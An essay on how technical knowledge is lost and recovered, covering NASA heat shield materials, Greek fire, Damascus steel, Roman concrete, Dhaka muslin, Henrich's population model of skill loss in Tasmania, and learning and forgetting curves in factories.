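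According to *It turns out that Orion's much-maligned heat shield performed really well* (2026), the steeper return cut the distance the capsule could fly after reaching the atmosphere from 4,800 nautical miles to 1,775, which leaves fewer places to land if the weather turns bad. From Artemis III onwards, NASA plans to use more permeable Avcoat and recover much of the lost range. It now specifies and tests for permeability, much as Y-12 now measures Fogbank's impurity.

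### The rayon factory

NASA has had less success in recovering another heat shield material, carbon phenolic, mainly because of a problem with a supplier. The material is a carbon fabric soaked in resin. American engineers first used it on ballistic missiles and then on probes to Venus and Jupiter, where the heating is far worse than on a return from the Moon. It was the only material that could survive the Galileo probe's entry into Jupiter's atmosphere in 1995, at about 47 kilometres a second.

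The carbon in the original version came from a particular kind of rayon, a textile fibre, and the factory that made it shut down in the mid-1980s. Venkatapathy writes that a ban has since stopped manufacturers from turning rayon into carbon, because the process has toxic by-products. Galileo's shield already existed by then, and no mission needed another for about thirty years, so the people who knew how to make one also dispersed. After workshops in 2010 and 2012, NASA's specialists reported that the capability had withered away.

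Of the spaceflight abilities discussed here, this one is arguably the most clearly lost. Rocketdyne could have restarted F-1 production in 1992 if someone had paid, and Textron did restart production of Avcoat. But a heat shield manufacturer with perfect records and all its former staff would still have had no yarn. It would also have needed a rayon factory and an acceptable way to process the rayon, and a few planetary probes would have given a textile mill little business. Other kinds of carbon phenolic remained available, and Orion's builders used one on the 2014 test flight, but engineers could not assume that a different fibre would behave the same way at Venus or Saturn.

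NASA therefore paid for a replacement, the Heatshield for Extreme Entry Environment Technology (HEEET), which was also meant to be more efficient than carbon phenolic. Its makers weave carbon fibres in three dimensions into two layers, then fill them with resin. The project began in 2014 and took five years to produce a system ready for use on a mission.

Recovering an old material can be a worse choice than replacing it. In the 1990s Martin Marietta revived SLA-561V, the heat shield material of the 1976 Viking Mars landers. The manufacturing process was twenty years out of date, and the company had to find substitutes for solvents and other ingredients that were no longer sold. The revived material protected several spacecraft. NASA then chose it for the much heavier Curiosity rover, but in tests in 2007 some samples failed within four seconds, at less than the peak heating expected on the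 mission. Nobody could find a testable explanation, and NASA switched to a newer material called PICA. Venkatapathy concludes that "atrophy is a fact of life" and that recovery can take substantial time and money. He also warns that engineers may understand a proven material less well than its record suggests. Viking's heat shield carried no instruments, so engineers could not tell how close it had come to failing.

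## Greek fire, Damascus steel, Roman concrete and Dhaka muslin

NASA's engineers usually knew when a supplier had closed and could sometimes call someone who had worked there, but historians of older techniques have a few texts, some surviving objects and a lot of legend. Popular accounts describe Greek fire, Damascus steel, Roman concrete and Dhaka muslin as lost secrets. This description is roughly right for Greek fire, partly right for Damascus steel and mostly wrong for the other two.

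### Greek fire

Greek fire was a burning liquid that sailors of the Byzantine (Eastern Roman) Empire sprayed at enemy ships through a bronze tube on the bow. It stuck to whatever it hit and kept burning on water. The Byzantines used it from about 673, when an Arab fleet was blockading Constantinople, until at least the 1180s, according to *Greek fire was the most devastating weapon in the Eastern Roman empire* (Charles, 2026). The chronicler Theophanes credited the invention to Kallinikos, an architect who had fled from Syria. But Theophanes also wrote that ships had spraying tubes a year or two earlier, so Kallinikos may only have improved an existing weapon.

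The Byzantine emperors guarded the secret of Greek fire closely. In the tenth century Constantine VII wrote that an angel had revealed the fire to the first Christian emperor, and that nobody must teach it to another nation. HistoryNet relates a tradition that only two families knew the whole process, the emperor's own and the descendants of Kallinikos. Modern scholars find the part about the descendants implausible and think it more likely that the state divided the knowledge by trade. The people who made the liquid would not have known how to heat and pressurise it, and the pump builders would not have known its ingredients.

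Enemies who captured Greek fire could not copy it. In 814 the Bulgars seized 36 of the tubes and a supply of the liquid, but apparently never managed to use them. The Arabs captured at least one fire ship intact in 827. They had a navy, petroleum weapons and an obvious motive to copy it, but they went on throwing their fire in pots and from catapults. This is good evidence that the recipe was only part of the secret. The weapon also needed a way to put hot, flammable oil under pressure, a nozzle, a suitable ship and a crew who could operate it without burning themselves.

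Historians now know roughly what Greek fire was made of. *‘Greek fire’ revisited* (Haldon, 2006) reports wide agreement that it was based on petroleum, and notes that a tenth-century Byzantine text lists sources of crude oil around the Black Sea and the Caucasus. Resin probably made it stickier. Historians are less certain how the Byzantines projected it. Only two texts mention heating the liquid over a furnace, and one of them is a Norse saga. The Greek scholar Th. Korres agrees that the liquid was based on petroleum but argues that it was thrown in projectiles by catapults.

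In 2002 Haldon built a full-size projector. His original reconstruction used a pump to pressurise a sealed bronze tank of heated oil, but even modern welding could not make the tank tight enough, so he put the pump between the tank and the nozzle instead. The machine then threw a flame of more than 1,000°C about 15 metres. Its fuel was a light crude oil from the region between the Black Sea and the Caspian, mixed with resin. The experiment makes it very plausible that Byzantine craftsmen could have built such a weapon, but it can't establish that they used this design.

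Nobody recorded how the Byzantines lost the secret of Greek fire. HistoryNet reports a conjecture by the historian Alex Roland that usurpers killed the few people who knew it during one of the empire's many coups. The series of coups that HistoryNet describes between 685 and 717 cannot be the explanation, because the Byzantines used Greek fire against another Arab fleet soon afterwards, against a rebel fleet in 821 and against the Rus' in 941. The secret might have been lost in a later coup, but there is no direct evidence of this.

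Charles suggests that the Byzantines either forgot how to project the fire or lost control of the places that supplied the oil. A third possibility is that they stopped maintaining the ships. When crusaders attacked Constantinople in 1203, the empire had been disarming for about twenty years. The defenders improvised fireships, but no report mentions Greek fire. It seems unlikely that the secret survived until the empire fell in 1453, though people often write that it did. Somebody would have had to keep it for more than two centuries after the last well-attested use of Greek fire.

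HistoryNet suggests that Greek fire was lost earlier, citing the princess Anna Komnene's description of a mixture of resin and sulphur that soldiers blew through reeds. This is weak evidence, because she was describing the defence of a city on land in 1108, where the weapon may have been a different and simpler one. She also described a sea battle in 1099 in which ships shot fire from bronze or iron lions' heads.

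Greek fire was also less useful than its reputation suggests. It had a short range and needed a calm sea and a favourable wind. The Russians attacked Constantinople four times in the late ninth and early tenth centuries and faced Greek fire only once. The Byzantines may have held it back partly to avoid its capture, but holding it back would have given the crews less practice.

The Byzantines kept Greek fire working for centuries, so secrecy alone probably didn't destroy the knowledge. But secrecy removed the usual protection against loss, which is having the knowledge in more than one place. If the Arabs had succeeded in copying the projector, a coup or an oil shortage in Constantinople would have ended production only there, and Arab descriptions might have survived. The American government took the same risk when it classified Fogbank.

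### Damascus steel

Two different products are called Damascus steel. The first is pattern-welded steel, which smiths made by hammering together strips of different iron and steel. The other is crucible steel, which was melted in a small closed pot. Each of the famous swords was made from a single ingot of crucible steel, and its pattern of wavy light and dark lines came from inside the metal. In *Rethinking Damascus Steel*, Feuerbach (2007) found no evidence that Crusaders coined the name after encountering the swords at Damascus, and thinks the name more likely comes from an old Arabic word for water.

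The metallurgist John Verhoeven told Extance, a science writer for Chemistry World, that Damascus steel was usually better than anything else available before the 1800s. But he called its reputation for being better than modern steel "completely wrong", citing a 1924 Swiss study that found German steel blades less brittle and just as hard at the edge.

Steelmakers and smiths, who might live thousands of kilometres apart, divided the work of making Damascus blades. The steelmakers heated iron with a source of carbon in a crucible to produce an ingot of about two kilograms, known in India as wootz. The smiths bought ingots and forged them into blades. They probably kept their methods secret and taught them only to apprentices. *The Key Role of Impurities in Ancient Damascus Steel Blades* (Verhoeven, Pendray and Dauksch, 1998) dates the last blades with the finest patterns to around 1750 and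 reports that smiths had probably stopped making even poor ones by the early nineteenth century.

European smiths had trouble with the steel long before that. In the 1720s the French scientist Réaumur obtained Indian ingots and could not find anyone in Paris able to forge them. The ingots contained a lot of phosphorus, which forms a compound that melts at forging temperature, so the steel cracked under the hammer. In 1985 specialists meeting in New York concluded that no living smith could reproduce the blades.

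Verhoeven then began working with Alfred Pendray, a blacksmith in Florida. For years Pendray produced blades that came close to the old pattern, but not reliably. Partly by accident, the pattern began to appear regularly after the two men started using a very pure commercial iron called Sorel metal. A more precise analysis than they had thought necessary showed that the iron contained about 0.04% vanadium, which came from the Canadian ore.

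By their account, when an ingot solidifies, the steel grows in branching crystals that push impurities such as vanadium into the gaps between them. Hammering flattens these gaps into thin sheets. Each time the smith reheats the steel, the heat dissolves some of its particles of iron carbide, a hard compound of iron and carbon. Vanadium slows the dissolving, so the particles in the sheets stay larger and grow at the expense of the others. After enough heating and hammering, the carbide lies in bands a few hundredths of a millimetre apart. Acid then darkens the steel between the bands and leaves the carbide white. In one series of tests, the particles were still scattered at random after 27 rounds of forging and formed clear bands by the seventieth.

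As little as 40 parts per million of vanadium is enough to produce the bands. Verhoeven and his colleagues analysed seven old patterned blades, and six contained between 40 and 270 parts per million. The seventh had less than 10, but it also had 500 parts per million of manganese, and 200 is enough to produce bands. These results fit the theory well, but the sample is small, because museums rarely let anyone cut up a sword, and it included no plain blades. Analysing plain blades of the same age would show whether they lacked the impurities.

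The experiments are stronger evidence that the bands form in the gaps between crystals. In *Damascus Steel Revisited* (2018), Verhoeven, Pendray and colleagues describe cooling two ingots with the same amount of carbon, one about four times as fast as the other. Slower cooling produces larger crystals, so it should put the bands further apart if they form in those gaps. The average spacing was 93 thousandths of a millimetre in the slowly cooled steel and 71 in the other.

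They also found a way to forge steel with as much phosphorus as the original. Pendray baked the ingot in iron scale for 10 to 12 hours, which gave it a soft skin of nearly pure iron that held the brittle interior together. He later obtained a partly forged bar from an old armoury in India. It had the same kind of skin, and when he finished forging it, the pattern appeared. So the team had probably rediscovered a step that the original smiths used.

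Verhoeven and his colleagues base a theory of the loss on these results. A smith could teach an apprentice how to bake and hammer an ingot, but could not have known about vanadium, and an ingot with it looks the same as one without. If the steelmakers' mine ran out, or traders could no longer reach it, smiths following the same steps would have got plain blades. They would eventually have stopped teaching the method, and by the time suitable ore turned up again, nobody would have known what to do with it.

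This would be the same kind of mistake as Fogbank's missing impurity, except that the change happened at the supplier and the smiths had no way to find it. But nobody has tested the theory on the Indian ores, and Verhoeven and his colleagues acknowledged in 1998 that they had no data on the impurities in them.

Feuerbach thinks that the boldly patterned blades came mainly from Central Asia and Persia, and that the ordinary wootz of southern India did not produce a bold pattern. Central Asia had several sites that made crucible steel on a large scale. She studied one of them, a ninth- or tenth-century workshop at Merv, in today's Turkmenistan, which she describes in *Damascus Steel and Crucible Steel in Central Asia* (2000). Its workers used about 2,000 crucibles and could have made up to 4,000 pounds of steel. They must have imported their iron, because there was no known ore nearby.

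If she is right, the exhaustion of one Indian mine cannot explain the end of the whole craft, though it might still explain the last phase. She makes an exception for Hyderabad, where Persians took part in the work. Verhoeven's team notes that its theory fits other writers' suggestion that all the well-patterned blades came from ingots made in southern India, apparently around Hyderabad. The two accounts also agree on cooling. Central Asian steelmakers let their ingots cool slowly inside the furnace, while Indian steelmakers took them out hot, and in the 2018 experiment, slow cooling spread the bands out, which makes a pattern easier to see.

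Another explanation is political. The historian Jaikishan told Extance that the British East India Company stopped wootz production in 1858, after the Indian rebellion, and that forest laws in 1862 cut off the charcoal. This convincingly explains why steelmaking collapsed in his region, but these events came a century too late to explain the loss of the finest patterns. Steelmakers in Sri Lanka still used crucibles in the early twentieth century. The pattern and the steel therefore seem to have disappeared at different times, and probably for different reasons.

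Feuerbach goes further and denies that the technology was ever secret or lost. *Collections* (2020), a series on the history of ironmaking, likewise criticizes the mystique around wootz. Both are right about the steel, since travellers described the basic process and archaeologists have studied it. However, Desai and Rehren (2023) caution in *A Droplet of Liquid Steel* that few ingots survive and that parts of the process remain speculative. The argument is weaker for the patterned blades, because *Rethinking Damascus Steel* names no workshop that carried the craft through to modern times.

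Some people reproduced the pattern before Pendray. The Russian metallurgist Pavel Anosov sent Michael Faraday a sword engraved with the date 1842, and its tip has a fine Damascus pattern, according to a thesis by Feuerbach quoted in Kiel University's *Confusing the Crucible Steel Issue*. Käthe Harnecker made patterned steel in Solingen, Germany, in 1924, though Kiel University's *The Great Verhoeven – Wadsworth Jousting Tournament* describes hers as less attractive than the best old blades. So the specialists who met in 1985 overstated the loss, at least for simpler patterns. Anosov had published his method in 1841, but Verhoeven's team objects that modern smiths could not make the blades from any of the earlier published methods, a problem much like the one Collins found with the laser.

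The same problem came up in a dispute between Verhoeven and two other metallurgists, Jeffrey Wadsworth and Oleg Sherby, who had published a recipe that did not depend on special impurities. Verhoeven tried it and got a pattern that looked fairly similar to that of the old blades with the naked eye, but quite different under a microscope. Wadsworth and Sherby replied that he had not followed their instructions, and he later admitted that he had not followed them exactly. Verhoeven has the better case, because Pendray's blades match the old ones inside as well as outside. But he has shown only one way to make such a blade, and the old smiths may have had several.

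Before Pendray died, he and Verhoeven published his procedure with photographs of each stage, and he worked with smiths from Jordan who wanted to learn it.

### Roman concrete

Roman builders made concrete from lime, volcanic ash and lumps of stone. The ash reacts with the lime, so the mixture hardens even under water. The Romans used it for harbours and for buildings such as the Pantheon, whose unreinforced dome is about 43 metres across. The recipe was never secret, and builders all over the empire used it. The architect Vitruvius wrote down the proportions in the first century BC, giving one part lime to three of ash for buildings and one to two for work in the sea.

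Vitruvius's book survived the fall of the western empire, and medieval masons never stopped making lime mortar. But they had lost the customers for large concrete buildings, which needed a government that could pay for them, organise thousands of labourers and move heavy materials over long distances. The Romans had shipped volcanic ash from the Bay of Naples as far as Caesarea, in today's Israel. A medieval bishop could have a stone church built without that kind of government. When engineers again needed mortar that would set under water, they could go back to the old ingredients, as John Smeaton did in the 1750s when he used Italian volcanic ash for the Eddystone lighthouse off the English coast.

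Vitruvius's recipe for Roman concrete may still have left something out. The concrete often contains small white lumps of lime, which scholars used to attribute to careless mixing. In *Hot mixing*, Seymour, Maragh and colleagues (2023) examined samples from the city wall of Privernum, south of Rome, and concluded that the builders had added quicklime, lime straight from the kiln, which reacts fiercely with water and heats the whole mixture. Vitruvius describes slaking the lime with water first, which would have released most of that heat before mixing.

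The lumps could help the concrete repair itself. They are brittle, so cracks tend to run through them. Water entering a crack dissolves some of their calcium, which then crystallises as calcium carbonate and fills the gap. To test this, the researchers made concrete with quicklime, cracked it and ran water through the crack. Within two weeks the water could no longer get through. Water kept flowing through a sample made without quicklime.

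The result demonstrates the mechanism well, but a test lasting weeks cannot establish why a wall has stood for two thousand years. Roman concrete also had the advantage of containing no steel bars to rust, and we judge it by the buildings that survived. If hot mixing was normal Roman practice, later builders lost a useful technique but not the ability to make concrete. Modern engineers can build much larger spans with reinforced concrete.

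### Dhaka muslin

Dhaka muslin was a cotton cloth so fine that admirers compared it to woven air. It came from the area around Dhaka, now the capital of Bangladesh, and depended on a local cotton plant called phuti karpas, which grew along the Meghna river. The plant's short fibres were hard to spin, and the thread snapped when it was dry, so spinners worked in the damp air of early morning and late afternoon. Many of the spinners were young women with sharp eyesight, and they learned by working alongside older women. Weavers then needed months to finish a single piece.

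Many people in the region had these skills, so no single death or coup could have ended them, but the market for their cloth collapsed. The Mughal court, which had bought the best muslin, lost its wealth and power. After the East India Company took control of Bengal in the mid-eighteenth century, it pushed down the prices it paid weavers, and British mills later undercut them with machine-made cotton. By the middle of the nineteenth century, very few people were making the finest grades.

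In 1772 William Bolts, a former Company merchant, wrote that some silk winders had cut off their own thumbs to avoid being forced to work. His report is evidence of how harsh the trade had become, and it seems to have grown into the popular story that the British cut off muslin weavers' thumbs to destroy the competition.

Once nobody was buying the finest thread, farmers had no reason to grow a cotton with little other use, and the plant disappeared from cultivation. This is the reverse of the theory about Damascus steel, in which the raw material ran out first and the craft followed. Weavers near Dhaka still make jamdani, a patterned muslin, but with coarser thread.

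In the 2010s researchers in Bangladesh tried to recreate Dhaka muslin. They compared the DNA of wild cotton plants with that of dried museum specimens and found a promising match, but could not be certain it was the same variety. Growing it did not restore the lost spinning skills. One team had to blend the new cotton with ordinary cotton to get a thread that would hold together, and wove saris with a thread count of about 300. Estimates for the best historical muslin run from 800 to 1,200. These figures are rough, because writers do not always make clear whether they mean the threads in the cloth or the fineness of the yarn.

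## How skills fade when few people practise them

Dhaka's spinners gave up making the finest thread because hardly anyone would pay for it. But people can also lose a skill they still want if too few of them practise it. Each generation then learns it slightly less well than the last, and nobody is good enough to make up the difference.

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich turned this idea into a mathematical model and used it to explain what happened in Tasmania. The model is useful for thinking about small groups of experts, but the Tasmanian evidence for it is weaker than its fame suggests.

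### What went missing in Tasmania

People walked to Tasmania from mainland Australia about 34,000 years ago. Between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago the sea rose and cut them off, eventually leaving a strait about 200 kilometres wide. *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich, 2004) argues that over roughly the next 8,000 years the Tasmanians lost a series of valuable skills. When Europeans began arriving in the eighteenth century, the islanders had no bone tools, fitted winter clothing, nets, fish hooks, barbed spears, spear-throwers or boomerangs. Men hunted with one-piece spears, rocks and throwing clubs. In a cool, wet climate, Tasmanians slung wallaby skins over their shoulders and greased their bare skin, while Aboriginal people across the strait wore snug cloaks of possum fur.

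Henrich acknowledges that this list mixes things the Tasmanians' ancestors had with things they may never have had. The bone tools are the best evidence of a real loss. At Rocky Cape, on the north-west coast, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools in layers 7,000 years old. In layers 4,000 years old there was one for every fifteen, and by about 3,500 years ago there were none. People had probably used some of these tools to make clothing, so the loss of bone tools may be linked to the loss of warm clothes. Fish bones also disappeared from the island's sites about 3,800 years ago, and when European sailors later offered the Tasmanians fish, the Tasmanians refused it with disgust.

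But their stone tools improved, becoming smaller and finer. Any explanation therefore has to allow for the same people getting better at one craft while losing another.

### The archery school

Henrich (2006), in *Understanding Cultural Evolutionary Models*, illustrates his model with archery. A grandmaster who scores 150 points in an examination trains 1,000 novices. Most of them score between 20 and 40, but a few do much better, and the best student becomes the next grandmaster. The school's standard rises if that student beats 150 and falls otherwise.

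Two numbers describe how hard archery is to learn. The most common result is 120 points below the teacher's, and this typical loss is called α. The spread of the results, β, is 20 points. Henrich assumes that the results follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided curve with a long tail of unusually high values, which people often use to describe extreme events such as floods. In a class of N students, the best score will on average be

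best score = teacher's score − α + β(0.577 + ln N)

where ln N is the natural logarithm of N. For 1,000 students this gives about 180, so the new grandmaster is 30 points better than the old one. Now suppose the school admits only ten students at a time. Its next grandmaster will score about 88 and the one after that about 25. To hold its standard, the school needs about 230 students per class.

The small school fails because ten students are too few to include someone exceptional. It has the best teacher available, and its students are as talented and hard-working as those in the large school.

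### How many people a skill needs

The model of a whole society works the same way. Everyone in a new generation tries to copy the most skilled person in the previous one. Among N people, the best is on average β ln N above the mean. Copying then costs the learners α − 0.577β on average, which is a little less than α because a few lucky learners pull the average up. Subtracting this cost from the teacher's advantage gives the change in average skill per generation:

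change in average skill = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

The spread β has a positive effect. If learners all make the same mistake, the next generation has nobody better to copy. If they make different mistakes, some of these will turn out to be improvements. Setting the change to zero gives the smallest population that can maintain the skill:

N* = e^(α/β − 0.577)

About 4,000 people lived in Tasmania when Europeans arrived, according to an estimate that Henrich uses. Suppose that all of them were learners. A fairly simple skill with α/β = 7 improves by 1.87β per generation, and about 620 people would be enough to keep it going. A hard skill with α/β = 9 declines by 0.13β per generation, because it needs about 4,550 people. (A chart in Henrich's paper shows the hard skill still improving slightly at 4,000, but his formula puts it just below zero.)

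The real number of learners was smaller. Men and women practised different crafts, and children and old people were not taking up new techniques, so Henrich puts N at 800 to 1,000. This makes a large difference to the hard skill:

| Learners (N) | Simple skill, α/β = 7 | Hard skill, α/β = 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 800 | +0.26β | −1.74β |
| 1,000 | +0.48β | −1.52β |
| 4,000 | +1.87β | −0.13β |
| 10,000 | +2.79β | +0.79β |

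With 800 learners, the simple skill still improves, but the hard one deteriorates quickly. This matches the pattern Henrich wanted to explain, in which stone tools improved and bone tools disappeared.

In the formula, difficulty also matters much more than population size. Doubling the population adds only 0.69β per generation, but raising α/β by one multiplies the required population by about 2.7. A skill with a ratio of 12 would need around 91,000 learners. A decline can also be too slow for anyone to notice, since a society losing 0.13β per generation takes about eight generations, much longer than a lifetime, to lose one β.

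N is the number of people who can learn from one another. A large population split into groups that never meet has a small N, as would an industry whose companies hide their methods from each other. Before the sea rose, Tasmanians may have belonged to a network that stretched far into Australia, so isolation could have cut their N sharply even if no one died.

In the model, a talented individual cannot reverse the loss for long. Someone might reinvent a good fish hook, but the next generation would copy it imperfectly, and with too few learners the improvement would fade again. Henrich uses this to explain why fishing did not return in almost 4,000 years. Bad luck alone, such as the only three net-makers dying in one winter, would explain it less well, because later generations could have reinvented nets.

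### Did the Tasmanians really lose hard skills?

*The empirical case against the ‘demographic turn’ in Palaeolithic archaeology* (Collard, Vaesen and colleagues, 2016) notes that bone points are the only tools the Tasmanians are definitely known to have stopped making. Bone points are easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end against something rough. The Tasmanians went on making woven baskets, waterproof shelters and bark canoes, which are all harder to make. If there were enough people to keep canoe-building alive, there should have been enough to keep making bone points.

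This is a serious problem for Henrich's account. His best reply is that a bone point is only one part of a larger craft. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues give the example of a bow in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*. If people forget how to make bowstrings, their bows become useless, and so does everything they know about arrows. Tasmanians might similarly have lost the difficult skill of making fitted clothes and then had no reason to make bone points, even though the points were easy to make. But this is a guess about clothing that has not survived, and the points could equally have disappeared because people no longer wanted fitted clothes.

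The evidence on fishing is disputed too. One archaeologist has argued that the old fish bones came from the stomachs of seals that the Tasmanians butchered, in which case they may never have fished much. Henrich replies that the later layers still contain seal bones but no fish bones. Other critics suggest that people with plenty of seals and shellfish had little reason to fish.

Henrich also overstated the contrast with the mainland. He wrote that the Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tool, while Aboriginal Australians across the strait had hundreds more. Collard and colleagues traced the larger figure to a rough guess at the combined total for several mainland tribes. A like-for-like count of the tools five Aboriginal groups used to get food gave 11 kinds in Tasmania and 11 to 16 elsewhere.

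They conclude that the Tasmanians were at the low end of the normal range. That is fair for the number of tools but less convincing for their complexity. The Tasmanians' tools had 15 parts in total, compared with 32, 42 and 63 for three of the other groups. The fourth group, the Tiwi, had 14, and they too lived on islands and had little contact with the mainland. In his 2006 paper, Henrich added up the parts in the most complex tool of each type and compared each group's total with the number predicted from its climate. Tasmania scored 7 against a prediction of 27.4, and the Tiwi scored 6 against 14.6. The people of Groote Eylandt, an Australian island whose inhabitants kept in touch with the mainland, were only just below their prediction.

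These comparisons suggest that isolation matters, but there are very few cases, and one is evidence against it. The Andaman Islanders had more complex tools than expected for their climate. Henrich suggests that they had picked up techniques from Asia, but concedes that there is little evidence for this.

A cold climate does not explain why Tasmanian tools were simple either. The people of Tierra del Fuego, at the southern tip of South America, lived ten degrees further from the equator and ate similar food. They had bows, nets, barbed spears and sewn capes. Making one of their bone-tipped arrows took fourteen steps and seven tools. They were also more numerous than the Tasmanians and had contact with larger groups to the north.

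### Who learns from whom?

In the model, everyone finds and copies the most skilled person on the island, which no real population does. Henrich argues that this assumption makes his conclusion harder to reach. If skills decline even when everyone learns from the best teacher available, they should decline faster when people learn from worse teachers.

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) reply in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* that the link between population size and skill depends on how people are assumed to learn. In their simulations, the link disappears if children copy only their parents, or if people copy whatever is most common. They cite several studies of small societies in which people learned mainly from their parents.

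Henrich had considered parents in 2004. If a fraction p of learners copy the best person and the rest copy a parent, his formula becomes

change in average skill = p[−α + β(0.577 + ln N)]

Change is slower, but the population needed to maintain the skill stays the same. Henrich and colleagues add that children in many societies first learn from their parents and later from experts. Among the Aka of central Africa, most people say they learned their skills from a parent, but boys and young men also learn hunting from great elephant hunters.

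The evidence for this two-stage pattern is good, but the formula implicitly makes the odd assumption that children who copy their parents lose no skill on average, since skill never changes when p is zero. If these children lost as much as everyone else does, and half the learners copied their parents, the simple skill in the table would need about 380,000 people instead of 620. The model's thresholds are therefore illustrations, not a sound basis for calculating how many experts a real craft requires.

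Henrich's result depends less on the shape of the curve. Vaesen (2012), in *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography*, replaced the Gumbel distribution with the ordinary bell curve and found that the result largely held. But shrinking then did only slight harm to populations above about 500. In this version, populations of a few hundred people or fewer are most at risk.

Another objection is that skill depends heavily on how long people practise, so a shrinking community can train its members for longer. It can also trade with neighbours, or accept a slightly worse catch. The anthropologist Dwight Read similarly argued that the Tasmanians may have found that some skills took too much effort to learn. Henrich answers that a young hunter on an island with no boomerangs has no way to know how much effort learning to throw one would take. His answer holds once a skill has gone, but it is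 less persuasive for the centuries before, when people could still watch others use the skill and judge whether it was worth learning.

Researchers have tried to settle the matter by comparing many societies. Collard and colleagues found eight studies that tested population size alongside at least one rival explanation. Six, all of hunter-gatherers, found no effect of population size, and most of these found that people had more elaborate tools where the food supply was riskier. The other two, of farming and herding societies, did find an effect. One of them, *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013), covered 40 groups and found that larger groups had more tools and more complex tools.

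Henrich and colleagues object that a census is a poor measure of N, because hunter-gatherers also learn from neighbouring groups. The objection is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to test, and the critics note that the farming studies used the same kind of census figures. Population size is probably not the main reason some hunter-gatherers have more elaborate tools than others, but that doesn't settle whether a difficult skill becomes fragile when few people practise it.

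One of the six studies suggests a way to tell whether people forgot a skill or chose to abandon it. On the central coast of California, between about 950 and 700 years ago, people gave up nets for hooks and lines, which caught less food per hour. The population had fallen, so they might have lost the skill. But people who are forgetting a skill should change slowly and return to something they already knew, and these people switched quickly to a new kind of hook. The researchers concluded that net fishing, which takes a team, had stopped being worth the effort. By the same test, the long decline of Tasmania's bone tools looks more like forgetting, although a slowly fading need for the tools would leave the same record.

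### Canoes and a Tongan weave

Like the Tasmanians, the people of the Torres Islands, a remote group in the north of what is now Vanuatu, seem to have lost something useful. Their ancestors must have arrived in seaworthy canoes. But the anthropologist W. H. R. Rivers reported in 1912 that, by the time of his fieldwork, the islanders had only crude bamboo catamarans, which were no use for fishing and too flimsy for travel beyond the islands. They still had the raw materials for canoes, and it is hard to believe that they had no use for a good boat.

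People in the neighbouring Banks Islands also lost canoe-building and went without canoes for a time. By the mid-nineteenth century, those on the largest island were gradually relearning it, but their canoes were cruder than the old ones and still could not travel beyond the local islands. This would count as a partial reinvention. Henrich admits that the records are not detailed enough to show why people lost the skill, so these cases only weakly support his model, though they are better evidence that a community can lose a technique it badly needs.

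A more recent case, from Tonga, includes measurements. After contact with Europeans, weavers there lost a technique that had impressed Captain Cook's expedition in the eighteenth century. People later began working out the method again from a tattered specimen in a museum. The anthropologist Adrian Bell studied women who were trying to learn the weave. According to Henrich and colleagues, the women's skill followed a Gumbel distribution, as the model assumes. Bell also used the results to estimate α and β, and found that the skill could plausibly decline if the instructors were not good enough. His study is much closer to real life than a simulation, but it covers one craft at one moment rather than over generations.

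### Testing the idea on students

Psychologists have studied the effect of group size in the laboratory, where, unlike on an island, they can control it. Science News Explores' *Bigger groups make better tools* describes the best-known experiment, by Maxime Derex and colleagues. The researchers divided 366 male students into groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. Each student watched a short video on making an arrowhead or a fishing net, then tried to draw one in a computer game. He played 15 rounds and could see how well others in his group had done before choosing whom to copy.

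The net was harder to make and earned more. Henrich and colleagues report that, as the model predicts, small groups were much more likely than large ones to give up on the net and settle for the simpler tool, after which they could no longer make the net. But Andersson and Read reanalysed the same data in *Group size and cultural complexity* (2014) and concluded that larger groups had done worse. The experiment is weak evidence on its own because the two teams drew opposite conclusions from it.

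Other results tend to support Henrich. *United We Improve* (Yong, 2013) reported that a second, independent team also found that larger and more sociable groups were better at maintaining complex skills. Researchers have since tried tasks including knots, jigsaw puzzles and virtual totem poles, and Henrich's group says that larger populations generally did better.

However, a 2010 experiment by Christine Caldwell and Ailsa Millen found no link between group size and skill. Henrich's group thinks the task was probably too easy, which would fit the model, since a few people are enough to sustain an easy skill. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after the result was known. Nicolas Fay and colleagues later found that a larger population can even hold improvement back. A critic suggested that their larger groups would have improved more if people had known whom to admire. In *Reply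 to Martens* (2019), Fay, De Kleine and colleagues accepted that this was possible but said it needed more evidence.

The disagreement may come down to whether learners can recognise a good teacher. A student with sixteen teachers to choose from can copy the best one if their scores are clear, but without scores he has more to read and no idea which of it to trust. Targets show archery students who shoots well, but in many trades nobody finds out for years whose work was best.

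The effect of population size also depends on what counts as a hard skill. Henrich means one that people copy badly. The economist Herbert Simon instead emphasised how much the parts of a thing depend on one another. *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture* tested a model built on Simon's definition, and Vaesen and colleagues report that population size then made a difference only under some conditions. Rockets and warheads are complex in both senses, so Henrich's curve is not a reliable guide to how many engineers they require.

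### How quickly a factory forgets

In Henrich's model, a society takes generations to lose a skill, but a factory can become noticeably worse at its work within a year, even while it is still open.

Economists have long known that manufacturers get faster with practice. Typically, each time a factory doubles the total number of planes it has built, the labour needed for the next one falls by a similar percentage. The simplest version of this learning curve counts every plane equally, however long ago the factory built it. Organisational forgetting means that old experience counts for less. Economists describe it with the formula

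E(t) = δE(t−1) + q(t−1)

E(t) is the factory's useful experience at the start of month t, q is the number of units it makes in a month, and δ is the share of experience that survives from one month to the next. If δ is 1, the factory loses no experience. If δ is 0.96, it loses 4% of its experience every month and has to keep producing to replace it.

If a factory's output is steady, its useful experience levels off at q/(1 − δ), which is 25 months' worth of production when δ = 0.96. If the factory then permanently halved its output, its experience would eventually halve too.

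Estimates of how quickly experience is lost differ widely. In *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings*, Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990) studied the American shipyards that built Liberty ships, a standard type of cargo vessel, during the Second World War. They estimated that a yard kept only about 75% of its experience from one month to the next, so a yard that stopped work would have about 3% left after a year. Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, used better data on the same ships and found a much slower loss of roughly 4 to 6% a month.

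*Learning and Forgetting* (Benkard, 2000) examines Lockheed's L-1011, a wide-bodied airliner. When Lockheed cut production in the 1970s, each plane took more labour to build, which an ordinary learning curve cannot explain. The paper estimates that the company kept about 96% of its experience from one month to the next, or 61% over a year. This is close to Thompson's figure, which makes both more believable.

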